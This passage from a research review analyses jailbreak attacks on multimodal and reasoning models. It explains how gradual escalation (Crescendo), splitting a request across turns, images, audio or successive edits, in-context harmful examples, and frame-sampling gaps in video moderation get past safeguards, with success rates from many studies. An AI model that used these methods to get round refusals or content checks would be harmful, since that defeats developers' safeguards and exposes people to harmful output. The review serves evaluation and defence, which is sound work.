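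The reasoning model R1-Onevision had lost much of the ability of its base model, Qwen2.5-VL, to refuse openly harmful requests. Averaged over ten categories of MM-SafetyBench, its harmfulness score on plain typed requests was 3.6 out of 5, compared with 1.5 for the base model. The gap was smaller with attack pictures (4.2 compared with 3.6), which already worked well on the base model.

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because Fang and colleagues instructed only the reasoning models to separate their thinking from their answers. In VisCRA's ablation, a request for step-by-step reasoning by itself raised success rates by 23 and 31 points, so the instruction may account for part of the gap.

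Fine-tuning could account for more of the safety loss in reasoning models than written reasoning does. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* (2026) cites earlier evidence that even harmless fine-tuning can erase a model's safeguards. A better test of the effect of reasoning would be to fine-tune two copies of one base model on the same questions, one with written reasoning and one without.

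Sima and colleagues made similar comparisons on HADES, with the original attack and with VisCRA. Each cell gives the attack's success rate against the base model, then against the reasoning model.

| Base model and reasoning version | Original HADES attack | VisCRA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, MM-Eureka-Qwen | 30.3% / 32.2% | 79.7% / 79.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, R1-Onevision | 30.3% / 65.1% | 79.7% / 83.2% |
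| InternVL2.5, MM-Eureka-InternVL | 26.3% / 34.6% | 61.2% / 66.3% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision, LLaVA-CoT | 3.2% / 25.3% | 69.5% / 79.9% |

With the original attack, the increase ranges from 2 to 35 points, and both extremes come from models built on the same base model, so how developers train a model to reason evidently matters a great deal. With VisCRA, the difference is at most about 10 points. An ordinary model told to reason through the picture is almost as vulnerable as one trained to reason, so developers can't avoid the problem by leaving out reasoning training.

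OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model, was the most resistant of the 11 models that Sima and colleagues tested. The original HADES attack succeeded on it in 0.4% of cases and VisCRA in 11.7%. Sima and colleagues note that o4-mini comes with safety monitors that also use reasoning, so it is unclear how much of this resistance comes from the model itself. But the results show that a system that reasons about pictures can still refuse most of these requests, so they don't support the paper's general conclusion that there is a fundamental trade-off between visual reasoning and safety.

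In *When Think-with-Image Meets Safety*, Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026) found a case where extra steps reduced attack success. Before sending each of 202 requests from MM-SafetyBench, they had the model solve a harmless visual puzzle with an image tool, a program that processes a picture and returns the result. The success rate fell from 36.1% to 23.8% on Qwen3-VL-235B, and it also fell on the six other models compared. When they replaced the tool's output with white or noisy images, the rate on Qwen3-VL-235B was still only 25.7%. When the earlier turn used only text, the rate was 38.1%.

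Tian and colleagues attribute the drop in attack success rate to a shift in the model's internal activity towards a pattern linked to safer behaviour. Because the extra steps concerned an unrelated puzzle, the experiment shows only that adding steps need not weaken refusals. It doesn't show whether reasoning about a harmful request strengthens them. The rate could also have dropped because the longer context made the models worse at answering. Giving them harmless requests after the same puzzle would test this.

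Other researchers have tried to steer the reasoning towards safety. *Think in Safety* (2025) presents a fine-tuning dataset that includes written reasoning about the risks of a request. *SaFeR-VLM* (2025) builds reflection and correction into the reasoning, and *Safe in Its Own Words* (2026) concerns self-guided safety training for multimodal reasoning models. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models* reports that intervening in only the first few reasoning steps restores safety without reducing reasoning performance.

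The last result is the most informative because it comes from changing the reasoning directly. Fine-tuning on safety reasoning probably also gives a model more examples of refusals, and those alone might improve its behaviour. To show that the reasoning itself helps, researchers would have to train a second model on the same requests and refusals without the reasoning.

### Decoding, commitment and late judgement

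A model might rebuild and answer a refused request because it is good at decoding disguised requests, because it feels the pull of steps it has already written, or because it judges the request too late. An attack's success rate can be split into two factors:

P(success) = P(request decoded) × P(model complies | request decoded)

Better decoding raises the first factor. Commitment to earlier steps and late judgement both raise the second.

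Two results suggest that an attack's effectiveness depends on how hard the request is to decode. VRSA's success rate rose as Zhao and colleagues added pictures, but beyond a certain number it fell. They attribute the fall to the model losing track of the intended meaning. With COMET, adding inference steps raised the success rate to nearly 100% at six steps, but the successful replies became less harmful. Yan and colleagues think this happened because the models had to devote more of their effort to decoding.

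Decoding can't be the whole explanation, because R1-Onevision also gave harmful replies to plain typed requests, which needed no decoding. The symbol code that Azulay and colleagues tested provides further evidence. It worked on Claude Haiku 4.5 more often in pictures than in text, although a code in pictures is unlikely to be easier to read than a similar code in typed words.

Commitment is a model's tendency to continue in the direction of its earlier text. Fang and colleagues scored the reasoning and the answers of three models separately on 1,000 attack prompts. When the reasoning was harmful, the answer was also harmful in 90.9% of cases. This correlation doesn't show that the reasoning caused the answer, because a model that fails to recognise a request as harmful could produce both harmful reasoning and a harmful answer. Harmful reasoning was sometimes followed by a safe answer, but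 the paper gives the share as 12.4%, 16.2% and 16.9% in different places.

Experiments that change the earlier steps are better evidence. Removing VisCo's invented conversation lowered its success rate, which is consistent with commitment, but it also removed information the model might need to understand the final question. The early interventions in *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models* avoid this problem because they leave the request unchanged, and they suggest that the opening steps strongly influence the outcome. Going along with just any earlier task is not enough, since an ordinary text-only turn before the harmful request changed the success rate by between −4.5 and +2.5 points in the seven models that Tian and colleagues tested.

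In late judgement, a model that could recognise a request as harmful does so only after it has begun to answer, or not at all. Sima and colleagues noticed that when a model began its reasoning by describing a harmful picture in detail, it often went on to refuse. VisCRA keeps that first step short, and it scored 15 and 18 points higher than the version that combined a covered region with a general request for reasoning. The refusal mechanism seems to respond to explicit harmful content in the model's own text, so an attack works better if little of that content appears early.

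Azulay and colleagues tentatively suggest that their swapped-object attack works because of a similar delay inside the network, where the model may settle on the hidden meaning in layers after those that trigger refusal. A model could have this delay between layers without having one between written steps, or the reverse.

A further experiment could separate commitment from late judgement. In the soup example, testers would stop the model once it concludes that the dish is onion soup. They would then ask for the recipe in a new conversation, to confirm that the model refuses the plain request. Returning to the original conversation, they would ask whether the rules allow the recipe, then let the model continue. If it answers no and then refuses, its judgement was sound but came too late in the original attack. If it answers no but still writes the recipe, commitment is the better explanation.

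## How conversations of several turns change what a model will answer

A multi-turn attack is an attack spread over several exchanges of one conversation. Each time the user writes, a chatbot normally receives the whole conversation so far, and its reply depends on all of it. If vₙ and tₙ are the image and text that the user sends at turn n, and yₙ is the model's reply, the probability of that reply is

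P(yₙ | v₁, t₁, y₁, …, vₙ₋₁, tₙ₋₁, yₙ₋₁, vₙ, tₙ)

In a multi-turn conversation, the model's earlier replies are part of its input, so an attacker can use text that the model wrote itself. A guard model that screens only the latest message receives that message's image and text (vₙ and tₙ) but none of the earlier turns.

Suppose again that a developer forbids its model to give out a recipe for onion soup. A user could escalate gradually, starting with a general question about French cooking and asking for slightly more detail each time. The user could also divide the request across turns, asking about the onions, then the stock, then the cheese, so that no single message contains the whole request. Either way, context accumulates, and a model that has already answered ten cooking questions may treat the eleventh more leniently than if it had come first.

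A long conversation also gives the user more chances to retry after a refusal, so a high success rate doesn't by itself show that the turns caused it.

### Crescendo and gradual escalation

*Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) introduced Crescendo, a text attack that much of the later work builds on. The attack opens with a harmless question about the general subject, and later messages refer to the model's replies and ask it to go a little further. Because the sensitive material comes from the model, the user's messages can stay innocuous throughout, and a filter on typed input has little to detect.

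Russinovich and colleagues suggest that Crescendo works because language models tend to continue patterns and give weight to recent text, particularly their own. They compare it to the foot-in-the-door effect in psychology, in which people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one. This is the commitment described in the previous section, except that the model continues from its earlier replies instead of its earlier reasoning steps.

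Researchers ran the Crescendo attack by hand on seven systems, including ChatGPT with GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 70B. The ten tasks ranged from a rant full of profanity to instructions for making a weapon. The attack succeeded in 69 of the 70 combinations of system and task, although in two of them it also set off a separate filter on the output. The researchers made up to four attempts at each combination, and when a model refused, they usually edited the refused message and sent it again. The result shows that a patient person could get past the safeguards of 2024, but not how often a single conversation would have worked.

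After a successful text conversation, ChatGPT and Gemini also generated pictures that they would have refused to make on a direct request.

### A request spread over story pictures

*MIRAGE* (You, Hooi and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that splits a harmful request into a setting, a character and an action, and uses an image generator to draw each one. The target model receives the three pictures in successive turns as parts of a story, plays a role in that story and infers what the pictures mean together.

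The MIRAGE tests covered six models, all since replaced: LLaVA-Mistral, Qwen-VL, InternVL, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4V and Grok-2V. Across two sets of harmful requests, the attack succeeded 43% to 66% of the time. Those rates may be too low because people reviewed only the replies flagged by Perspective API, a Google tool that detects toxic language. Calmly worded instructions for a crime could have gone unflagged and been counted as safe.

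To test the effect of the turns, You, Hooi and colleagues put all the pictures and text into a single message. They tested this only on the three open models, and the success rate fell by 10.6 to 17.3 percentage points. The single-message version still succeeded in 28% to 39% of cases, compared with 2% to 12% for the plain typed requests. Sending the material over several turns therefore accounts for 23% to 43% of MIRAGE's advantage over a direct request, depending on the model and test set. Even that share may be too high, because these early models may have processed three pictures at once poorly, in which case part of the drop came from misreading the material and not from better recognition of harmful requests.

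One test on Gemini 1.5 Pro divided the same content among different numbers of pictures. The attack's success rate rose from 12.3% with one picture to 65.6% with three, then levelled off at 67.0% with four and five. Each picture was sent in its own turn, so the increase could have come from the extra pictures, the extra turns or both. A single picture that has to convey the setting, the character and the action is also harder to draw clearly and to interpret.

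### Success rates by length of conversation

In *SafeMT*, Zhu, Dai and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of 10,000 test cases to measure how risk changes as conversations get longer. They collected 2,000 harmful queries with pictures and had GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash write four conversations for each query, one each of two, four, six and eight turns. The conversations use role play, examples of harmful answers, pictures in place of sensitive words, and late changes of topic. The researchers rewrote any part of a conversation that contained a refusal.

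The table gives the attack success rate in per cent for the average of all 17 models and for five of them.

| Target model | Single query | 2 turns | 4 turns | 6 turns | 8 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 17 models | 19.0 | 33.2 | 43.7 | 44.7 | 49.1 |
| GPT-4o | 15.4 | 35.8 | 46.8 | 49.3 | 50.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 17.5 | 32.2 | 33.9 | 36.0 | 42.8 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 20.5 | 47.2 | 50.6 | 50.9 | 54.8 |
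| Llama-3.2-90B-Vision | 10.7 | 19.1 | 30.2 | 35.3 | 42.2 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 41.4 | 42.4 | 54.1 | 51.5 | 54.2 |

All 17 models gave more harmful replies in eight-turn conversations than to single queries. About four-fifths of the average increase had happened by the fourth turn, and five models did slightly better at six turns than at four.

Part of the increase comes from other differences between the test cases. The single queries used none of the four techniques, so the jump from one turn to two combines the effect of a conversation with the effect of a jailbreak method. Many of the queries were also included because open models had apparently blocked them, which would keep the single-query rates low. The rise from 33.2% at two turns to 49.1% at eight is better evidence of the effect of conversation length, since the techniques stayed the same, but longer conversations can also contain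 more examples of harmful answers.

The judge, GPT-4o-mini, matched human labels on 89% of a sample. In finance, health and law, it counted a reply as unsafe if the reply didn't include a reminder that it was not professional advice. Some of the "successful attacks" were therefore ordinary answers without a disclaimer, which probably explains why every model's attack success rate on financial advice was above 65%.

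Zhu and colleagues also proposed a Safety Index, which gives more weight to failures in short conversations and penalises models whose results vary between lengths. Its first factor is

1 − Σ wₖ × ASRₖ, with wₖ proportional to e^(−k)

where k is the number of turns. With lengths of 1, 2, 4, 6 and 8, single queries get 70% of the weight, two-turn conversations 26%, and all the longer ones together 4%. The reasoning is that a model which fails early is easier to misuse, but the effect is that this part of the index hardly registers how a model behaves in long conversations. The success rates by length are more informative.

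### Harmful intent at the end or at the start

In an escalating conversation, the user reveals the harmful goal in the last question. A user may also state the harmful goal first, get a refusal, and then ask questions that look innocent. *MTMCS-Bench* (Liu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested both patterns with three-turn dialogues about everyday photographs.

In Type A dialogues, the first two turns are harmless and the third reveals the goal. In Type B, the user reveals the goal in the first turn. For example, a Type B user might share a photograph of a kitchen, say they want to make the forbidden onion soup, and then ask in a later turn how much longer the onions in the pan need. A model that judges only the last question would answer it.

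Each unsafe dialogue has a safe version with the same picture and nearly the same wording. In the soup example, the safe version would open with a plan to make an onion tart, which the developer allows, so the model should answer the question about the onions. A model that refuses everything or answers everything can't do well on both versions. The benchmark contains 12,032 dialogues and 18,048 questions about what the user wants.

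Liu and colleagues tested 15 models. For each unsafe dialogue, they asked the model to pick the user's intent from four options. Separately, they had GPT-5-mini rate the safety of the model's replies from 1 to 5. The table gives the results for five models.

| Target model | Harmful intent identified, Type A | Harmful intent identified, Type B | Safety score, Type A | Safety score, Type B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
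| GPT-5.2 | 74.8% | 94.3% | 3.40 | 4.50 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.7% | 96.0% | 4.32 | 4.00 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77.2% | 94.5% | 3.90 | 4.50 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 56.1% | 84.5% | 2.25 | 3.57 |
| Llama-3.2-90B | 50.1% | 80.0% | 2.49 | 2.27 |

Liu and colleagues describe Type B conversations, in which the user states the goal first, as generally easier. That is clearly true of identifying the intent, where 14 of the 15 models did better in Type B. But the safety score rose for only nine models and fell for six, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Llama-3.2-90B identified the harmful intent far more often in Type B, yet its replies became slightly less safe.

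A model can evidently recognise a harmful goal when asked about it and still help with the follow-up questions. The multiple-choice format may exaggerate this gap, because one of the four options draws attention to the harmful intent by stating it. Caution also reduced helpfulness. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest safety score in Type A but scored only 2.75 out of 5 for helpfulness on the safe versions of Type B, compared with 4.15 for GPT-5.2.

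The pictures did not consistently lower the models' safety scores. Llama-3.2-90B and Claude Opus 4.5 scored lower when Liu and colleagues replaced the pictures with written descriptions.

### Attacks that adapt to each reply

*Multi-Turn Adaptive Prompting Attack on Large Vision-Language Models* (Choi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces MAPA, an attack that, unlike a prewritten conversation, can adjust when a model hesitates. An attacker model plans the conversation, decides at each turn whether to include a picture, and goes back a step if the replies drift away from the goal. On 60 requests from HarmBench, MAPA succeeded in 98.3% of cases on LLaVA-1.6, 100% on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 91.7% on Llama 3.2 Vision 11B. On GPT-4o-mini it succeeded in 88.3% of cases, compared with 53.3% for the best of three earlier multi-turn attacks.

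Pictures helped only when the attack used them selectively. Choi and colleagues added generated pictures to Chain of Attack, an existing text method, and its average success rate on the three open models fell from 70.6% to 57.2%. Most of the drop came from Llama 3.2 Vision, where the rate halved, apparently because the model detected harmful content in the pictures and responded more cautiously. On a smaller set of 30 requests, MAPA without pictures succeeded in 82.2% of 90 trials and the full version in 88.9%, a difference of six successes.

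MAPA also sends more queries than the older attacks. When Choi and colleagues let Chain of Attack use a similar number, its average success rate rose to 85.0%, compared with 96.7% for MAPA. The extra queries accounted for more than half of MAPA's original lead.

### More turns or more attempts

*Multi-turn Jailbreaks Are Simpler Than They Seem* (2025) applies this objection to multi-turn attacks as a whole. It argues that they do about as well as simply repeating a single-turn attack, once the comparison allows for the attacker's retries. If each attempt has a probability p of succeeding and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

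1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A tester who compares one direct request with a conversation that allows ten tries could therefore measure success rates of 5% and 40% even if the earlier turns did not make the model any more likely to answer.

The same arithmetic applies to a well-known result about circuit breakers, a defence that trains a model so that its internal activity is disrupted when it starts to produce harmful content. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) cites an average success rate of 3.8% for single-turn attacks on a model with this defence. Automated Crescendo attacks, which allowed up to ten turns and ten retracted messages per run, succeeded in 54.2% of runs. The paper takes this as a sign that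 the defence does not generalise well to conversations, but at least one of twenty independent attempts with a 3.8% success rate would also succeed about 54% of the time.

The close match is partly luck. The early turns of a Crescendo attack don't ask for anything harmful, so they don't count as attempts in the formula, and the two figures come from different requests. The paper also notes that its automated judges did not always apply its definition of success. But the calculation shows that a gap of this size can arise even if a model has no special weakness to conversation.

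The argument's weak point is its assumption that attempts are independent. In Choi and colleagues' tests, a single attempt with MAPA succeeded in 80.0% of cases. If attempts were independent, three would have succeeded in 99.2%, but plain repetition reached only 84.4%, because most requests that failed on the first attempt also failed on the next two. The VisCo results in the previous section showed the same pattern. If half the requests had a 10% chance of success per attempt and half had none, the average would still be 5%, but ten attempts would succeed on 33% of requests instead of 40%. If the attack always worked on 5% of requests and never on the rest, repeating it would not raise the success rate.

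*MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared five multi-turn text attacks under equal limits on turns, retries and total queries. The limits and the choice of judge both changed the ranking of the attacks substantially, and some methods lost much of their advantage. Repeated random sampling from one fixed strategy could rival methods that invent new strategies. This supports part of the repeated-attempts argument, since repeated random attempts can replace much of the planning. But each sample was a whole conversation, so the result doesn't show that single messages would have done as well.

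Zhao and colleagues ran a more direct test with VRSA, the attack that spreads a request over a series of pictures, by keeping the content the same and changing only how it arrived. GPT-4o received the pictures either all in one message or one at a time, in which case it described each and then reasoned about the whole series. Both versions succeeded on 66% of the 50 requests, with almost identical harmfulness scores (3.94 and 3.90 out of 5). A test this small could easily miss a difference of ten points, but there was no sign that the turns helped. MIRAGE did succeed less often when its turns were removed, though on older models that may have handled several pictures less well than GPT-4o does.

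*M2S* (2025) found something similar with text. Its methods rewrite a multi-turn jailbreak as one long prompt, and on many models these prompts worked as well as the original conversations or better. The rewriting starts from a finished conversation, so an attacker might still need several turns to discover what works.

In *MultiBreak* (2026), by contrast, multi-turn conversations succeeded more often than single prompts with the same harmful aims, and success increased with the number of turns. But the single prompts came from a different method, so the comparison reflects the quality of the two methods as well as the number of turns.

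The best evidence that multi-turn conversations change what a model will answer comes from *SoK* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2026), a review of multi-turn attacks on text models that includes its own experiments. The experiments compared a direct request, a conversation in which the user kept rephrasing the refused request, and a conversation of similar length that escalated gradually.

| Target model | Direct request | Persistent rephrasing | Gradual escalation |
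|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 34% | 37% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43% | 45% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 12% | 18% | 71% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5% | 9% | 44% |

Making the conversation longer had little effect by itself, but escalating gradually over the same number of turns roughly doubled the success rate on DeepSeek-V3 and raised it several-fold on GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. In a second experiment, the researchers changed only the sensitivity of the questions before the harmful one. On Llama 3, the attack succeeded in 82% of cases when the questions grew steadily more sensitive, compared with 48% when their order was random and 46% when mild questions were repeated. On three of the seven models, at least one of the other arrangements worked as well as steady escalation.

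These results are evidence against the idea that any long conversation weakens a model's refusals. They don't fully rebut the repeated-attempts argument, because the persistent user never started a new conversation. Each new try followed a visible refusal, which probably made another refusal more likely. By the formula, three to eleven independent attempts at the direct request would match the escalation results on these four models. The real number would be higher because attempts are not independent, but measuring it would require an experiment with fresh conversations and equal numbers of queries.

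The content and order of a conversation matter more than its length, and splitting the same content across several messages often makes little difference. Retries account for much of the difference in many published comparisons of multi-turn and single-turn attacks. The number of retries is still part of the real risk for a developer, because a hostile user can retry too.

### Earlier exchanges as evidence

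An attacker can also make a model more likely to comply by filling the context with examples in which an assistant answers harmful questions. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (Zhang, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) explains this effect with a simple probability model. It treats a multimodal model as if it had two modes, a safe one that usually refuses and a harmful one that usually complies. In this account, safety training makes the harmful mode unlikely without removing it, and each example is evidence that the conversation fits the harmful mode.

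Let C be the set of examples d₁, d₂, …, and let λ be the probability of the harmful mode before any of them. Bayes' rule then gives

log [P(harmful | C) / P(safe | C)] = log [λ / (1 − λ)] + Σ log [P(dᵢ | harmful) / P(dᵢ | safe)]

where the probability of each example also takes the earlier ones into account. If pₛ and pₕ are the chances of a harmful reply in the safe and harmful modes, the overall chance is

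pₛ + (pₕ − pₛ) × P(harmful | C)

If λ is 10%, the odds of the harmful mode are 1 to 9. If an exchange in which an assistant gives out the onion soup recipe is twice as likely in the harmful mode as in the safe one, each such example doubles those odds. Three examples make them 8 to 9, a probability of 47%, and five make them 32 to 9, or 78%. Examples of refusals would lower the odds.

The experimental results generally went in the predicted direction. On all seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5, more harmful examples led to more harmful replies. When the attack worked through images, GPT-5.4's rate of harmful replies rose from 15.8% without examples to 33.6% with four, 44.5% with eight and 52.2% with twelve. Qwen3-VL-8B's rate was 57.7% with eight harmful examples, but 27.1% when six of the eight were harmless, close to its 26.3% without examples.

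Zhang, Mistry and colleagues then spread the same examples over several turns on Qwen3-VL-8B.

| Type of attack | Four examples, one message | Four examples, several turns | Eight examples, one message | Eight examples, several turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 49.2% | 47.1% | 57.7% | 52.2% |
| Text | 43.5% | 38.2% | 53.1% | 47.1% |
| Mixed | 52.6% | 46.0% | 58.5% | 54.4% |

They conclude that the accumulated evidence matters but its timing does not. The rates are similar, although the multi-turn version's rate was 2 to 7 points lower in all six comparisons. Like the VRSA result, this does not support the idea that multiple turns by themselves weaken a model's safeguards.

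The experiments support the exact formula less well. If every example carried equal weight, and the harmful mode always produced a harmful reply while the safe mode never did, each group of four examples would multiply the odds of success by the same amount. On Qwen3-VL-8B with image attacks, the first four examples multiplied the odds by 2.7, and the next two groups by 1.4 each. The account can still fit these results if later examples partly repeat earlier ones, or if the harmful mode sometimes refuses, but with those assumptions it could fit almost any curve that rises and then flattens.

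The evidence for two modes is also indirect. Zhang, Mistry and colleagues clustered Qwen3-VL-8B's internal activity during its replies and found that two clusters fit better than one, three or four. But these clusters could simply correspond to refusals and compliant answers, which would involve different internal activity whatever had caused them.

This rough account may explain why rephrasing a refused request worked so poorly in Li, Wulianghai and colleagues' tests. Every refusal left in the conversation would count as evidence for the safe mode. The Crescendo researchers edited refused messages and the SafeMT researchers rewrote refusals, which removed some of that evidence. None of these studies tested this explanation by varying only the refusals. The account also doesn't explain much about divided requests. Separate answers about onions, stock and cheese are harmless and give the model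 hardly any evidence of a harmful mode, but the user can still combine them into the recipe.

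## Audio, video and step-by-step image editing

An attacker can also split a request across sounds, video frames or successive edits to a picture. Some multimodal models, called omni-modal models, accept text, images, audio and video together. Others produce pictures or video instead of text.

### The same request in 24 forms

*Omni-SafetyBench* (Pan, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models that refuse a request in one form also refuse it in others. It contains 24 versions of each of 972 harmful requests taken from existing test sets. Four use one kind of input, eight pair text with a picture, video or audio, and twelve combine text and audio with a picture or video. The pictures and videos show the harmful subject, its name in printed text, or both. The audio is synthetic speech, with or without background noise.

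In the soup example, a model might receive a picture of onion soup, a recording of the words "onion soup" and a typed request for the recipe. The picture and the recording both contain the forbidden subject, so a filter on either one could catch it. The benchmark therefore tests whether models still refuse when the kind of input changes, but not whether they detect harm that exists only in the combination of inputs.

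A model that mishears a request may give a harmless answer without being safe. Pan and colleagues therefore had each model describe its inputs and counted only the cases it had understood. If A is the share of those cases with a harmful reply and R is the share with a refusal, the safety score is

(1 − A) × (1 + 0.5R) / 1.5

The consistency score is e^(−5σ), where σ is the standard deviation of the safety score across the 24 versions. The table gives the rate of harmful replies (A, in per cent) and the consistency score for six of the 11 models.

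| Target model | One kind of input | Two kinds | Three kinds | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.3 | 9.3 | 11.3 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 6.8 | 19.8 | 27.5 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.9 | 25.6 | 36.8 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 11.2 | 21.5 | 24.2 | 0.62 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 17.6 | 47.3 | 60.2 | 0.45 |
| Unified-IO 2 | 60.3 | 57.8 | 64.9 | 0.83 |

All 11 models had lower safety scores with three kinds of input than with one. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Omni scored above 0.6 on both average safety and consistency. The consistency score means little by itself, since Unified-IO 2 scored highest on it by being consistently unsafe.

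The published safety scores for Gemini 3 Pro don't fit the formula. Its score for three kinds of input is 0.75, but the formula can't give more than 0.72 when a model gives harmful replies in 27.5% of cases. Recalculating from the published rates lowers its average safety score from 0.78 to about 0.69, which is still above 0.6.

A model can also be less safe with some kinds of input than its average score suggests. When requests came as noisy speech with text, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave harmful replies to 50.8% of the requests it understood.

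Pan and colleagues then gave MiniCPM-o 2.6 extra safety training and measured the rate of harmful replies again, in per cent.

| Extra safety training | Text | Printed text in a picture, with text | Speech with text | Picture, speech and text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.6 | 62.3 | 49.8 | 61.3 |
| Text only | 5.7 | 40.5 | 26.8 | 40.1 |
| Pictures and text | 5.6 | 13.6 | 16.9 | 25.2 |

These results suggest that safety training on text carries over only partly to speech, as with still images. The two training sets also differ in content and training method, so the table doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the pictures. Software can transcribe synthetic speech, just as it can a wrapper image. The benchmark didn't include sounds whose meaning a transcript would lose, such as a sarcastic tone of voice.

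### Harm spread across several inputs

*MCBench* (Luong, Vu and colleagues, 2026) used 1,196 pairs of safe and unsafe scenes to test whether omni-modal models can judge safety when it depends on sights, sounds and speech together. The models did well on physical harm and property damage but struggled with social and legal harm. They often labelled a safe scene unsafe because of one worrying detail, much as models did with sets of harmless pictures.

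*Multi2AV-Safety* (Jiang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for generators that produce video with sound. Its 11,024 harmful requests cover all 11 possible combinations of two or more of text, images, audio and video. In 1,450 of them, no input is harmful on its own, and in another 7,224, only some inputs are. The researchers first tried AI judges, but these agreed unanimously on only 62% of outputs and missed some harm that arose from picture and sound together, so three experts rated every output.

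The attacks succeeded in 91.7% of cases on the open generator LTX-2 and 34.0% on Seedance 2.0, a commercial service with its own safeguards. On Seedance, the success rate ranged from 36% to 66% for the seven combinations that included text and from 6% to 21% for the four that did not. Text may help the generator produce the intended scene, so the lower rates without it don't necessarily mean the safeguards worked better.

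Harmless inputs can also make a guard model miss a harmful one. GuardReasoner-Omni, a guard that accepts all four kinds of input, flagged 88% of openly harmful four-part requests when every part was harmful and 56% when only one was. In a separate test, when Jiang and colleagues kept the harmful part the same and added harmless ones, the share flagged fell from 73% to 56%. The same guard flagged 90.1% of the requests in Omni-SafetyBench, where the inputs repeat the harm, but only 71.5% of those in Multi2AV-Safety. The weakness that researchers found with pictures and text therefore extends to audio and video, at least for guards. None of these studies repeated the caption test from VE-Safety, which would show how many of the requests need the sound or video.

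### Harm in the order of video frames

Checking a video frame by frame misses harm that depends on the order of events. Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *The Temporal Moderation Gap*, studied a common type of checker that gives each frame a harm score and blocks the clip if

max(s₁, s₂, …, s_T) > τ

where s₁ to s_T are the scores of the T frames and τ is a threshold. Suppose a developer forbids clips of someone putting onions into a pot but allows clips of someone taking them out. Either clip could be the other played backwards. Reversing the frames doesn't change the highest score, so the checker must block both clips or neither.

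The researchers rebuilt such safeguards from open-source tools and tested them with LTX-Video, an open video generator. They used 52 descriptions of harmful actions from an existing benchmark and generated four clips for each. For 32.7% of the descriptions, at least one clip passed the checker even though a model given the frames in order classified it as harmful.

The checker examined only eight of each clip's 97 frames. Checking every frame would have caught 35 of the 107 clips that got through in this test and in others with reworded or different descriptions. The other 72 had no frames that the checker would flag as harmful.

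Cao, Guo and colleagues also showed 61 of the harmful clips to 110 people, each of whom saw the material in only one form. People rated 70.6% of the clips harmful enough to block when the frames were in order, 16.0% when they were shuffled and 12.9% when they were reversed. Shuffling can make a clip unintelligible, but a reversed clip still moves smoothly, so the changed order of events probably explains the drop. People who saw only eight still frames rated 59.8% harmful enough to block. A checker might therefore do much better by examining a few frames together, without analysing motion.

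The exact size of the problem is uncertain because the researchers set the threshold using only 30 harmless clips, and other plausible thresholds gave rates from 27% to 62%. Their results also don't show how often commercial services fail, since those may use different safeguards.

Retries inflated the measured success rate in the study. An automated search for better prompts seemed to succeed in 46.7% of cases, but that figure came from scoring the same clips that the search had picked as its best. With new random seeds (the numbers that determine which clip a generator produces from a prompt), the rate was 7.5% per clip.

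Sampling frames also causes failures when video is the input. In *Failures to Surface Harmful Contents in Video Large Language Models*, Cao, Song and colleagues (2025) inserted harmful material into videos and asked five models about them. The models usually failed to mention it in more than 90% of cases, partly because they processed only a few widely spaced frames. A model can't refuse a request because of something it never processed, although this failure isn't itself a jailbreak. Neither video study tests whether a model refuses a request whose parts appear at different points in an input video, which would be the closest equivalent of VRSA and MIRAGE.

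### Edits that look acceptable one at a time

An image editor takes a picture and an instruction and returns a new picture. If xₙ is the picture after n edits, eₙ is the latest instruction and G is the editor, then

xₙ = G(xₙ₋₁, eₙ)

The new picture depends on all the earlier instructions through xₙ₋₁, but a filter on the latest instruction receives only eₙ. Suppose a developer forbids pictures of onion soup. A user asks for a bowl of brown broth, then adds sliced onions, toast and melted cheese in separate edits. Adding cheese is harmless in most pictures, but here it completes the forbidden one. As with gradual escalation in dialogue, the user's goal becomes clear over several turns. A check on the finished picture could still detect the soup.

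In *Chain-of-Jailbreak Attack for Image Generation Models via Step by Step Editing*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024) provided early evidence that splitting a refused request into a series of edits can get a model to fulfil it. They took 150 requests that four image services had refused and split them into 1,070 series of edits. Human judges rated 62.3% of the series successful on GPT-4o, 54.8% on GPT-4V, 32.5% on Gemini 1.5 and 27.6% on Gemini 1.5 Pro. The paper also gives rates of 60% to 86% for a sample of 50 requests, but each request had several series and so several chances to succeed.

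About four-fifths of the tests involved pictures of written slogans, which text-recognition software could have checked in the finished image. Having the models describe the final picture before drawing it stopped about 95% of the attacks, which suggests that they could detect the harm once they had described the picture.

*UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) made a fairer comparison by keeping the intended harmful picture the same and changing only how the user asked for it. The table gives success rates in per cent.

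| Target model | Direct text request | Single edit | Four-turn edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.4 | 29.0 | 31.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 44.0 | 51.6 | 53.9 |
| Qwen-Image | 73.1 | 57.4 | 53.9 |
| BAGEL | 66.8 | 55.0 | 60.2 |
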